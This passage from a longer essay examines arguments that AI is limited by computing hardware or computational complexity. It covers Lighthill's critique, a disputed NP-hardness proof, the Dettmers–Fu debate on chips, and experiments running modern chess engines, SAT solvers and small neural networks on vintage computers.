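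A computer a thousand times as fast finishes the seven-step sequences in 22 seconds, so the extra speed has bought two more steps. In general, with *b* choices per step, a computer *S* times as fast looks further ahead by

log *S* ÷ log *b* steps,

which is 2.03 when *S* is 1,000 and *b* is 30.

James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, criticized AI in a 1973 survey for Britain's science funding agency. Meyer (2018) defends the survey in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* and describes its main target as work meant to connect automation with the study of the nervous system and so produce intelligent robots. Much of that work used mathematical logic, in which a program derives consequences from stored axioms. Lighthill argued that the number of possible derivations grows explosively on practical problems. If he was right, programs that could handle toy problems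 would fail on real ones, and faster computers would hardly help.

McCarthy accepted the arithmetic. His remedy was *heuristics*, shortcuts such as alpha-beta, the rule for ignoring irrelevant chess moves that he described in 1974. For example, a chess program finds that the opponent's best reply to move A is worth 8 points to the opponent. The first reply it checks to move B is worth 9. Move B is already worse than move A, so the program can skip the other replies to B.

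At its best, alpha-beta reduces the number of move sequences to be searched to about its square root, which matches McCarthy's example of examining a thousand positions instead of a million. A search with thirty choices at each move then grows as if there were only about five and a half.

| Effective choices per step | Extra steps from a thousandfold speed-up | Extra steps from a millionfold speed-up |
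|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 5.5 (alpha-beta at its best) | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |

The table shows that good heuristics make speed more useful, though McCarthy treated them as an alternative to it. Deep Blue examined roughly 50,000 to 100,000 times as many moves a second as MacHack had in 1965. Without pruning, that speed would have let it search about three steps deeper. With alpha-beta at its best, it could search six or seven steps deeper, which in chess was enough to beat the world champion.

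Meyer thought the combinatorial explosion would eventually limit chess programs. He predicted in 2018 that "more and more of the best players will be able to defeat computers", because grandmasters were finding unusual openings that the programs handled badly. That hasn't happened. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that chess and Go are hard in exactly the sense that some writers expected to keep computers from doing mathematics, and that computers now win at both games.

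Mathematics is a better test of Lighthill's argument, since he was criticising programs that used logic. McCarthy conceded in 1974 that theorem-proving programs did far worse than human mathematicians, because nobody had a good way to give them heuristics about a particular subject. If each of the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis offered only two choices, the number of candidate proofs would have more than five million digits. No computer could search that many proofs, so Alpöge and Claude must have had very good guidance about where to look.

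McCarthy was right that the remedy was heuristics, which make blind search unnecessary. He expected people to work them out and write them down, but a neural network acquires them in training, which takes an enormous amount of calculation, so fast computers turned out to be a way of getting them.

### A proof that nobody can learn to be human

Lighthill's argument was about search, but a more recent one, which its proponents present as a theorem, is about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. They argue that she must fail even if she has perfect data and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

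1. Dr. Ingenia collects examples from a distribution 𝒟. Each example is a pair, a situation *s* and something that a person might do in it, *b*.
2. She wants a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way a little more often than chance would. Let *B* be the set of all behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that a person might show in situation *s*. The program must satisfy Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*), where *n* measures how long a description the situation needs. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, though no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, random behaviour scores 1%, and she has to do only slightly better.
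3. Computer scientists already know a hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program that short does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which.
4. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". If it came back with a program that beat the coin, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable, so she can't have such a method.

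This kind of difficulty is called *NP-hardness*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the time needed to solve the worst cases of such problems grows faster than any fixed power of their size. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within "the next few decades or so" will be at best a "decoy", and that the impressive performance of present systems cannot scale up.

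The argument goes wrong in its fourth step, where 𝒟 changes meaning. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that 𝒟 begins as the distribution of human behaviour and ends as any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns how people behave need not also work on strings labelled with a cryptographic function. The argument therefore establishes only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

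Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection. Every step of the mathematics still holds, so the proof would also rule out learning to label those photographs, which neural networks did in 2012. In case someone objects that this was a fluke on an intractable problem, he gives an easier example, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would rule this out too, although a computer can do it by adding up the numbers.

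To repair the proof, someone would need to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn from photographs far more easily than a method with no such bias would, and somebody may find a bias that suits human behaviour equally well.

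One possible repair to the argument is that people can carry out algorithms that scramble their input beyond recovery, so some human behaviour would be unlearnable. Guerzhoy agrees that no program could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad, a random key used only once. But that failure isn't interesting, and another person without the key couldn't predict the messages either.

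Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI *is* learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the limitation they invoke, such as tasks that no program can compute, that take too long or that no system can learn. It uses the flaw in van Rooij and colleagues' proof as an example of why sceptics should state their claims formally. That seems fair to them, since Guerzhoy could find the mistake only because they wrote their argument out as mathematics.

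The theorem's standard of success is also low. A chatbot's reply to an ordinary question is far more likely than a random string of words to be something a person might say. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule this out for sufficiently complicated situations. No number of good replies contradicts the theorem, because it describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, and its defenders can always say that larger situations will defeat the machine. To make the prediction testable, they would have to name a level of complexity at which performance will collapse. The sufficiency claim has the reverse problem, since it names no threshold for success.

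### Only as good as a person

Even a sound proof of NP-hardness would not rule out AI. Such proofs usually concern a program that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the hardest, something people don't do.

The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. Gwern reports that people have nonetheless solved a problem of that size exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. That error would add less than five kilometres to a 10,000-kilometre trip, too little for a traveller to notice, and no human planner could find as good a route.

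Gwern lists other ways round a hard problem. A program can use randomness and accept a small chance of error, or it can specialise in the cases that come up in practice. Its owners can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly does much better once someone paints lines on the floor.

Chemistry has been used to support the argument from complexity. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who noted that simulating molecules was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Naam mentioned protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially difficult. Later, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins without simulating the folding. Natural proteins are easier than the worst case because evolution selected them partly for folding reliably. The network could also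 learn from thousands of structures that biologists had already measured.

More generally, complexity can't separate people from machines. Hardness results of this kind might apply "to human brains just as well as to electronic computers", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it in a passage that Gwern quotes. To outperform people, a machine needs only better heuristics than the ones they inherited from evolution. If a task is infeasible for every kind of computation, either people can't do it or their brains do something other than compute.

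Complexity theory is more useful against claims that a superintelligence could do anything. Adams (2026) criticizes such ideas in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. A very clever machine would still face problems too large for it to solve, but that is no reason to think that achieving human-level ability is one of them.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of better chips

The physical argument starts from the chips themselves. Tim Dettmers, who works at the Allen Institute for AI, made his name with methods for storing and training AI models in fewer bits. In December 2025 Dettmers published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (He later said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text, from his dictated thoughts.)

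Useful computation, he wrote, requires doing arithmetic and moving numbers to where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors have made the arithmetic very efficient. Moving numbers takes more time and energy over longer distances, which is why a chip's larger memory caches are slower than its small ones, although they use the same technology. Most of the area of a modern chip is now memory. Engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second, but they couldn't supply it with numbers fast enough to use that capacity.

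Dettmers thinks that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that designers can add only once, such as special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Each halving of the bits lets a chip move twice as many numbers at once, but only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. His own research suggests that designers already have the best formats, and that going further would gain speed only by wasting memory, or save memory only by losing speed. He also expected improvements in connecting chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

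This matters because the argument also assumes that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal improvement in a model needs ten times as much computation as the last. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a developer can get the tenfold increase for the same money by waiting less than seven years. If it stops improving, the runs after a billion-dollar training run will cost ten billion, a hundred billion and a trillion dollars. Neil Thompson and colleagues had earlier made a similar extrapolation of the cost of better neural networks. Dettmers predicted that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

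Dan Fu, who leads research on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered within a week. According to his figures in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), the best recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, used only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically perform. Running finished models often used less than 10%. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because the models in use in late 2025 had been trained on older chips and people had yet to see what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips could do.

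Full use of the chips would multiply training compute by at most five. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold every year, so this would replace roughly one year of growth. There is more room for improvement in running models, where software that raised chip use from 5% to 50% would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of ten. Fu also counted on training with 4-bit numbers, which Dettmers had already listed among the improvements that can be made only once. On these figures, Fu has shown that the limit is further away than Dettmers thought, but not that there is no limit.

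They also disagree, less openly, about why 80% of the capacity sits idle. Fu blames software. But if chips sit idle because memory can't supply data fast enough, as Dettmers says, then some of the capacity that manufacturers advertise will never be usable, however good the software.

Results from 2026 give Fu some support on this point. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, measured how fast a new Chinese model ran from the day of its release and found significant improvements over the following weeks. That is much too quick for new chips, so some of the unused performance was due to software. In November, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, reported in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium3 chip beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance for its total cost, and that it made good use of both its arithmetic and its memory. This counts against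 the view that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 but doesn't refute it, because a buyer's costs include the seller's profit, and a rival can win on price by taking less profit.

Fu's point about the lag held up well. According to *Limitless: An AI Podcast*, Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024, the leading laboratories began receiving them around the end of that year, and another 6 to 12 months passed before the chips were powered up. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang announced in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra, trained on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, had achieved AGI. Huang sells the chips, so his opinion about AGI needn't count for much. But Fu was waiting for a cluster of that size, and the model trained on it came two and a half years after Nvidia announced the chips.

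Increasing model size alone has also given disappointing results. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released a massive new model in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and shut it down in July.

Dettmers wrote that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. There was no plateau in the following year, when AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and finished software tasks of about a working week. The later of his two deadlines for scaling doesn't pass until the end of 2027. The claim in his title is even harder to refute, because he counts a machine as AGI only if it can also do people's physical work, and proving a theorem is no evidence of that.

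The weak point of Dettmers's essay is the step from limits on chips to limits on AI. Even if chips never improve again, AI will keep improving as long as methods do. He says that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is "close to physically optimal", but he gives no figure for how close. In the same essay he warns that small companies with few chips have nearly caught up with the leaders, and that research could make the leaders' hardware a liability.

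His own work shows what methods can do without a better chip. In January 2026 he described improving a small model that fixed essentially none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a standard test of programming. He noticed that it kept misspelling function names, and adding a search for the nearest real name raised the score to 7%. Closing tags that the model had left open brought it to 14%, and further repairs brought it to 24%, one point below the much more famous GPT-4o.

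### Quantum computers and chips like brains

Some people think AI needs a different kind of machine. People can easily escape refutation by switching to this claim after a failure, so each version of it needs its own test.

The mathematician Roger Penrose made the most ambitious version of the argument. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) presents it, along with an earlier one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a case against AGI. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mathematician's mind is not a formal system or a computer program. Penrose looked to quantum effects in the brain to explain this ability.

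The usual objection is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. A computer can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true. Nobody knows whether the system that would describe a human brain is consistent, and the inconsistencies in most people's beliefs suggest that it isn't.

A quantum computer would not answer Penrose's objection, because an ordinary computer can simulate one, though perhaps extremely slowly. Neither can do what he thinks brains do. His claim would gain support if people could reliably solve a class of problems that no program can, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. It would lose support if experiments showed that quantum states in neurons vanish too quickly to affect when the neurons fire. A computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count against his claim less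 than one might expect, because a program that listed every possible proof would eventually reach that one, and Penrose never denied this.

A more modest claim is that AI needs quantum computers for their speed. This is refuted for any task that an ordinary computer can already do, and there are now many. For the remaining tasks, proponents would have to say which calculation a quantum computer would speed up. For blind search, the best known quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of steps. A program could then look about twice as far ahead in the same number of steps, which is no better than alpha-beta pruning can do on an ordinary computer in the best case.

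Brain-like, or *neuromorphic*, chips imitate neurons that communicate in brief pulses, and keep memory next to the circuits that use it. Placing memory there is a sensible response to Dettmers's complaint about moving numbers. But a digital computer can simulate such a chip, so the claim that AI needs one must be about speed or energy.

If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it does about 270 times as many operations per joule as Byrnes's gaming card, which draws about 450 watts. The advantage falls to a factor of about three if the brain does 10¹³ operations a second, and rises to 27,000 if it does 10¹⁷. Nobody can say how much energy a brain-like chip would save without knowing how much the brain computes, which is still disputed.

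Some people go further and think that human-level AI will never matter much, because running it on computer chips would take extraordinary resources. Byrnes disagrees, but in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he considers what would follow if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs. At 450 watts each, the GPUs would draw 4.5 megawatts, as much as 225,000 human brains, and hiring a person would be far cheaper. This version of the claim includes a number, which makes it easier to test. A robot that did a day's ordinary housework under the control of a single gaming card would refute it.

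## Experiments that run newer programs on older machines

In 1994 no desktop computer could beat the world chess champion at the slow pace of a championship match. People have since written much better programs, so an experimenter can now test whether the computers were too slow or the programs too weak by limiting a new program to as much calculation as a 1994 desktop could do. If the new program still plays at the champion's level, the 1994 desktop was fast enough.

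### Kasparov's rating on a 1994 desktop

Such tests are easy to score in chess because players are rated on a common scale, called Elo. A player rated 100 Elo above an opponent should win about 64% of the points in a long match, and one rated 400 Elo above should win about 91%. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016. He limited the number of positions the program could examine in each game instead of running it on an old computer. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against a series of older programs. He then used published speed tests to find which real computers could examine that many positions under tournament conditions.

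Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at the speed of a 2019 computer, about 100,000 MIPS. Its rating dropped below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS, and to 2850, Kasparov's rating, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, delivers about 70 MIPS.

Moravec put Deep Blue's chess hardware at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. Programs on ordinary computers took much longer to catch up with people. According to AI Impacts, the top machine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first overtook the top human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. With Stockfish 8, a desktop could have done this about twelve years earlier, so anyone who said in 1994 that no program could play as well as Kasparov on a desktop was wrong.

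Hippke thought his figures for computing power might be off by 20%, and his dates by up to two years. Neither error matters much when the gap between old and new programs is a factor of a hundred or more. The ratings are less certain, because matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the differences between them. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports that Stockfish's developers found a difference of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 by playing Stockfish against itself, while a rating list that covers many programs puts the difference at 379. If the same thing happened in the 2020 experiment, the slowed-down versions were stronger than their ratings implied, and Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on less than 68 MIPS.

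He also gave the program the same amount of memory at every speed, which favors very old machines. Stockfish usually uses 128 megabytes, which was possible on a 486 but uncommon. But he reports that changing the memory alters the rating by only a few points.

Petersen's *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament* reports a match between Stockfish 12, running on a Motorola 68000-family processor at only 45 MHz, and the Tasc R30, a dedicated chess computer rated 2350. Stockfish won 41 games and drew one. It was clearly the better program, but the result is too lopsided to give it an exact rating.

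### What extra speed is worth

Doubling a program's speed tends to add fewer rating points the faster the program already runs. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found in the late 1970s that each doubling added about 100 points, with signs that the gain shrank at higher ratings. Hippke found that the gain shrank much more when he repeated his own experiment in 2021. Halving Stockfish 8's time from 90 seconds a game to 45 lowered its rating by only 14 points, while each halving at very low speeds lowered it far more.

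Houdini 3, a program from about 2013, has a different curve. The ratings below assume that it has a rating of 3200 when it examines about 4 million positions per move.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points gained from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1280 | 303 |
| 16,000 | 2100 | 208 |
| 128,000 | 2643 | 136 |
| 1,024,000 | 3028 | 93 |
| 4,096,000 | 3200 | under 70 |

Stockfish 8 starts to gain less than 70 points per doubling of speed at about 1 million positions per move, and Houdini 3 does so at about 4 million. The value of speed therefore depends on the program as well as on chess, so we can't use one program's curve to predict how much another would gain from a faster computer.

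Better programming has also achieved less at the steep end of the curve, where hardware is slowest. Hippke found that the gap between Stockfish and the programs of the 1980s shrinks on the 386 computers of that decade. "On very slow hardware, you can't do very much," he wrote. He guessed that future chess programs would never gain more than a factor of a thousand in efficiency. That guess concerns programs nobody has written, and McCarthy would not have accepted it.

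### Are newer programs just better suited to newer machines?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to answer the question in his title. Chess programmers write for the computers they have. A technique that helps when a program searches a billion positions may be useless when it searches a thousand, so a new program can be far better than an old one on a new computer but only slightly better on an old computer.

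He proposed two matches. In the first, both programs start at the old computer's speed, and the experimenter slows down the new program until they play equally well. In the second, both start at the new computer's speed, and the old program gets more and more time until it catches up. Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old computer's power in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second. Then the new program is 100 times as efficient even on the old machine, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from being better suited to the new machine.

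Hippke had already run something like the first match, but he found the second harder to arrange. Fritz, the strongest commercial program of 1997, was the obvious choice for the old program, but it couldn't communicate with modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6 from the mid-1990s. Stockfish played it overnight and won all 1,000 games. A perfect score shows that one program is much better but not by how much, so he rented a server and played 1,911 more games. Rebel drew 18 of those and won none, which put it about 940 rating points behind.

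The new computer had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points, from 2415 to about 2689, with roughly 200 times as much calculation. Rebel on its old computer was rated 1,215 points below Stockfish 13 on a new one, so faster hardware accounted for 23% of the gap and the better program for the rest.

Hippke also measured how much more calculation the old programs needed to play as well as the new ones. Christiano later used Hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer chess championship.

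| Programs | Conditions | Extra calculation the older program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8 | Playing strength of the 1995 champion | about 50 times |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Rebel examines 16 million positions per move | 800 times |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 3 examines 10 million positions per move | about 27 times |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Games of 30 seconds or less | 32 times |

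The first two rows suggest that Christiano was right to worry, because the new program's advantage is much larger when the old program gets a modern amount of time. But those rows compare different programs, so computer speed may not explain all of the difference. The two Stockfish rows show nearly the same result, but both tests used fast games on recent computers, and one had only ten games. Nobody seems to have run Christiano's pair of matches cleanly with one old program and one new one.

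Even the smallest of these factors counts against the necessity claim. In 1995 a team with Stockfish 8 could have won the championship on a computer with a fiftieth of the winner's power. The reverse is much harder, and Christiano thought that nobody could practically scale up the old programs to the standard of 2015. In another forum test, *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Stockfish 18 came out ahead of Houdini with nine seconds per game to Houdini's 15 minutes.

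### Twenty years of logic solvers

A similar experiment outside chess used *SAT solvers*, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true if A and C are true and B is false. A formula with 200 variables has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of true and false values. SAT is a standard NP-hard problem.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old and new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III at 467 MHz and a 2019 Xeon at up to 3 GHz. On each machine they ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem, and there were 200 problems.

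| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 solved | 80 solved |
| New solvers, average | 94 solved | 191 solved |
| Old solvers, problems that at least one solved | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, problems that at least one solved | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than the old solvers on the new computer. The two teams tied at 124 problems when counting every problem that at least one team member solved.

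On the 1999 computer, the new solvers solved at least 37 problems that all three old solvers failed to solve. A researcher in 1999 who concluded that those problems needed a faster computer would have been wrong.

The table also shows why it is hard to say what share of progress comes from hardware. A new computer adds 27 solved problems to the old solvers' average but 97 to the new solvers'. A new program adds 41 on the old computer and 111 on the new one. Upgrading both adds 138, about twice the sum of the gains from upgrading each alone on the old system. (The number of solved problems is a rough measure, because the test set contains many problems of middling difficulty, and a modest improvement can bring a lot of them within reach at once.)

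Donald Knuth's solvers, which Fichte and colleagues also tested, give a clearer comparison because Knuth wrote them all in the same style, without special tricks for particular hardware. His version of the basic method from the 1960s tries a value for each variable and backs up when it meets a contradiction. It solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. His more modern solver also works out which choices caused each contradiction and adds a rule against repeating them. It solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Learning from contradictions helped on both machines but far more on the new one, which makes it a scale-dependent innovation.

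MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, did worst of the three new solvers on the old computer. It solved 77 problems, 29 fewer than Glucose, a program three years older. Fichte and colleagues suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. They decided against an open contest, in which developers could adapt new solvers to old machines, because it would be unfair to the old solvers. That is sensible for measuring progress, but such a contest would be ideal for testing the necessity claim, because a program written today for a Pentium III would count too.

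The comparison has other limits. The old computer had advantages that a machine in 1999 lacked, because it ran a 2019 operating system and the researchers compiled the programs with modern software. They also warned that another set of problems might give a different result.

### A digit recogniser from 1989

Unlike most chess programs and SAT solvers, neural networks learn from examples, so an experimenter can ask whether an old computer could have both trained and run a better network.

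In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had about 9,760 *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learned from 7,291 small pictures. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or 5%.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022. The original pictures seem to have disappeared, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the Sun workstation, and his copy made 82 mistakes. He then added newer methods one by one without making the network bigger.

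| Version | Mistakes in 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Newer formula for scoring its answers during training | 87 |
| Also a newer method of adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Also training on pictures shifted by one pixel | 43 |
| Also simpler units, some of them switched off at random during training | 32 |
| Copy of the 1989 network, trained on 50,000 pictures | 54 |
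| All the newer methods and 50,000 pictures | 24 |

The newer methods alone removed 50 mistakes, and more data alone removed 28. Together they removed 58, so the two fixed some of the same mistakes.

The better methods also needed less computation than adding more data. Karpathy estimated that they would have lengthened training in 1989 from three days to almost twelve. The run with more data and the old method went through 50,000 pictures 100 times, about 30 times as many presentations as in 1989. That would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation, and the researchers would also have had to find people to label the extra pictures.

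The 1989 workstation was therefore powerful enough to train a network with less than half the original's error rate, and the trained network would have run as fast as the original. Karpathy tested every change on the same 2,007 digits, so luck may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

After that he found no more easy improvements. He tried a small transformer with about as many parameters as the old network, and it did worse. Other inventions of the past 33 years mainly help much larger networks. He concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the network further.

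### Language models on vintage computers

In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that wants people to run AI on their own machines, bought a Windows 98 computer on eBay for £118.88. It had a 350 MHz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company adapted 700 lines of Karpathy's code and compiled them with 26-year-old software. The program generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

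| Parameters | Tokens a second | Time for a 100-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39 | under 3 seconds |
| 15 million | 1.03 | about 1.5 minutes |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) | 3 hours |

(Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives 35.9 tokens a second for the smallest model, the figure EXO posted with its video.)

The Pentium II processes roughly 10 to 15 million parameters a second at every model size. To generate five tokens a second, it would need a model of at most 2 or 3 million parameters. The billion-parameter model doesn't fit in the computer's memory, so EXO estimated its speed by running the part that did fit and measuring how quickly the computer could read the rest from disk.

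The fastest model is also the least useful. It writes simple stories, and a reader of Tom's Hardware called its output "one step above complete gibberish". The billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2, can answer questions, so it is a better test of what a 1998 computer might have done. If EXO's estimate is right, a 1998 home computer with enough disk space could have produced every reply that the model produces today, at three hours a reply. That speed would rule out only tasks that need a faster answer, such as conversation.

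Hobbyists have since moved to even weaker machines. Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025) describes a version of the 260,000-parameter story model for the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, which needs 2 megabytes of added memory. In April 2026 another programmer ran a transformer with about 25,000 parameters on an unmodified Commodore 64. According to AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026), it runs at 1 MHz, fits on a floppy disk and takes about a minute per token.

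Soul Player C64 writes mostly broken sentences. One commenter on Hacker News was fairly sure that a much simpler program, which chooses each word by how often it follows the previous few, would predict text better. If so, the newer method does worse than the older one on the Commodore 64. Karpathy's small transformer also did worse than an older method.

Damien Boureille went further and *trained* a transformer on a 1970s minicomputer, a PDP-11/34A with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network, described in *ATTN/11* (2026), has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a list of eight digits. An ordinary program can do this in a line or two, as Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) points out, but the network has to learn from examples that the first digit goes last, the second goes next to last, and so on, whatever the digits are.

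Boureille's first version, in the programming language Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours of training on the real machine, which he thought too long for a computer that many people had to share. He cut the number of training steps from 1,500 to 350, mostly by choosing separate learning speeds for different parts of the network. He also rewrote the program in the machine's own instructions, replaced decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, and looked up difficult functions in a table. Each step then took about one second instead of 15. The network got every digit right after 5.5 minutes, about 70 times as fast as the first version would have been. Dave Plummer, a retired Windows developer, repeated the experiment on a PDP-11/44 in about 3.5 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*.

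A research laboratory of the late 1970s therefore had enough computing power to train a transformer, though only a tiny one on a toy problem. Such a model is far less capable than one that can hold a conversation.

### Is chess typical?

A critic replied to Christiano that chess is a poor guide to AI. Chess programs improved slowly for decades as small tricks accumulated, which is partly why their progress is so well documented. In other fields, the critic wrote, a single paper can turn an impossible calculation into an easy one, while some problems have had good methods since the early days of computing, and progress on them has come almost entirely from faster machines. Christiano replied that other fields still provide some evidence. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in several of them, he would expect something similar for neural networks.

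Hardware's estimated contribution is larger in the historical record than in Hippke's experiment. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson et al., 2022) found that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, depending on the field. But "explains" is a statistical term here. Computers and programs both improved year after year, so it is difficult to separate their effects using records alone. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running the same program on two computers.

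For tasks that involve sensing, Hippke expected memory and deadlines to set a hard limit. He doubted that anyone could run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the program. A car must detect a pedestrian in time to stop, so it can't spend three hours on the computation. Moravec drew the same distinction between reasoning and vision.

Programs that use neural networks also seem to perform less well on old hardware. In Hippke's tests, Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the computation. Very old machines may not have enough memory to hold Leela's network.

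According to another of Christiano's commenters, the modern Go program KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur even on one processor core and with almost no search, a level older programs can't reach on a large cluster of computers. Measured by the computing power needed to run the program, this is an even larger software gain than Stockfish's. But the commenter credited it mainly to hardware, because nobody could have trained KataGo's network on the ordinary processors of twenty years earlier.

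### Running a program and finding it

Running Stockfish on a 486 refutes the claim that no program could play like Kasparov on that computer, but it does not show that anyone with a 486 could have written Stockfish.

Moravec's argument that fast computers help people find efficient programs fits chess very well, because testing small improvements can take so much computation. Suppose a programmer adds a trick worth five rating points and tests the new version against the old one. After 100 games, chance alone can easily shift the result by 35 points, which is too much to detect the gain. After 10,000 games the uncertainty is about 3.5 points, and the gain is just becoming detectable. At four hours per game, those games would take a single 486 more than four and a half years. A programmer could play faster games or borrow more computers, but a program built from hundreds of small tricks would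 still need an enormous number of trials.

Later versions of Stockfish rely on modern computers even more directly. Since version 12 they have evaluated positions with a small neural network, so Petersen's slow processor benefited from training it could not have done itself. Christiano wanted to exclude such ready-made knowledge if producing it took more computation than was available to the old programmers. Hippke's 2020 result is less affected by this problem because Stockfish 8 has no such network.

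The gap between running a model and training it is wider for language models. EXO's Pentium II ran the 15-million-parameter model at about one token a second. If the model had to be trained on a billion tokens, processing them just once at that speed would take 31 years, and training takes more arithmetic than running the model. A 1998 computer could have run the model within minutes of receiving it, but training it would have taken thousands of such computers or many decades.

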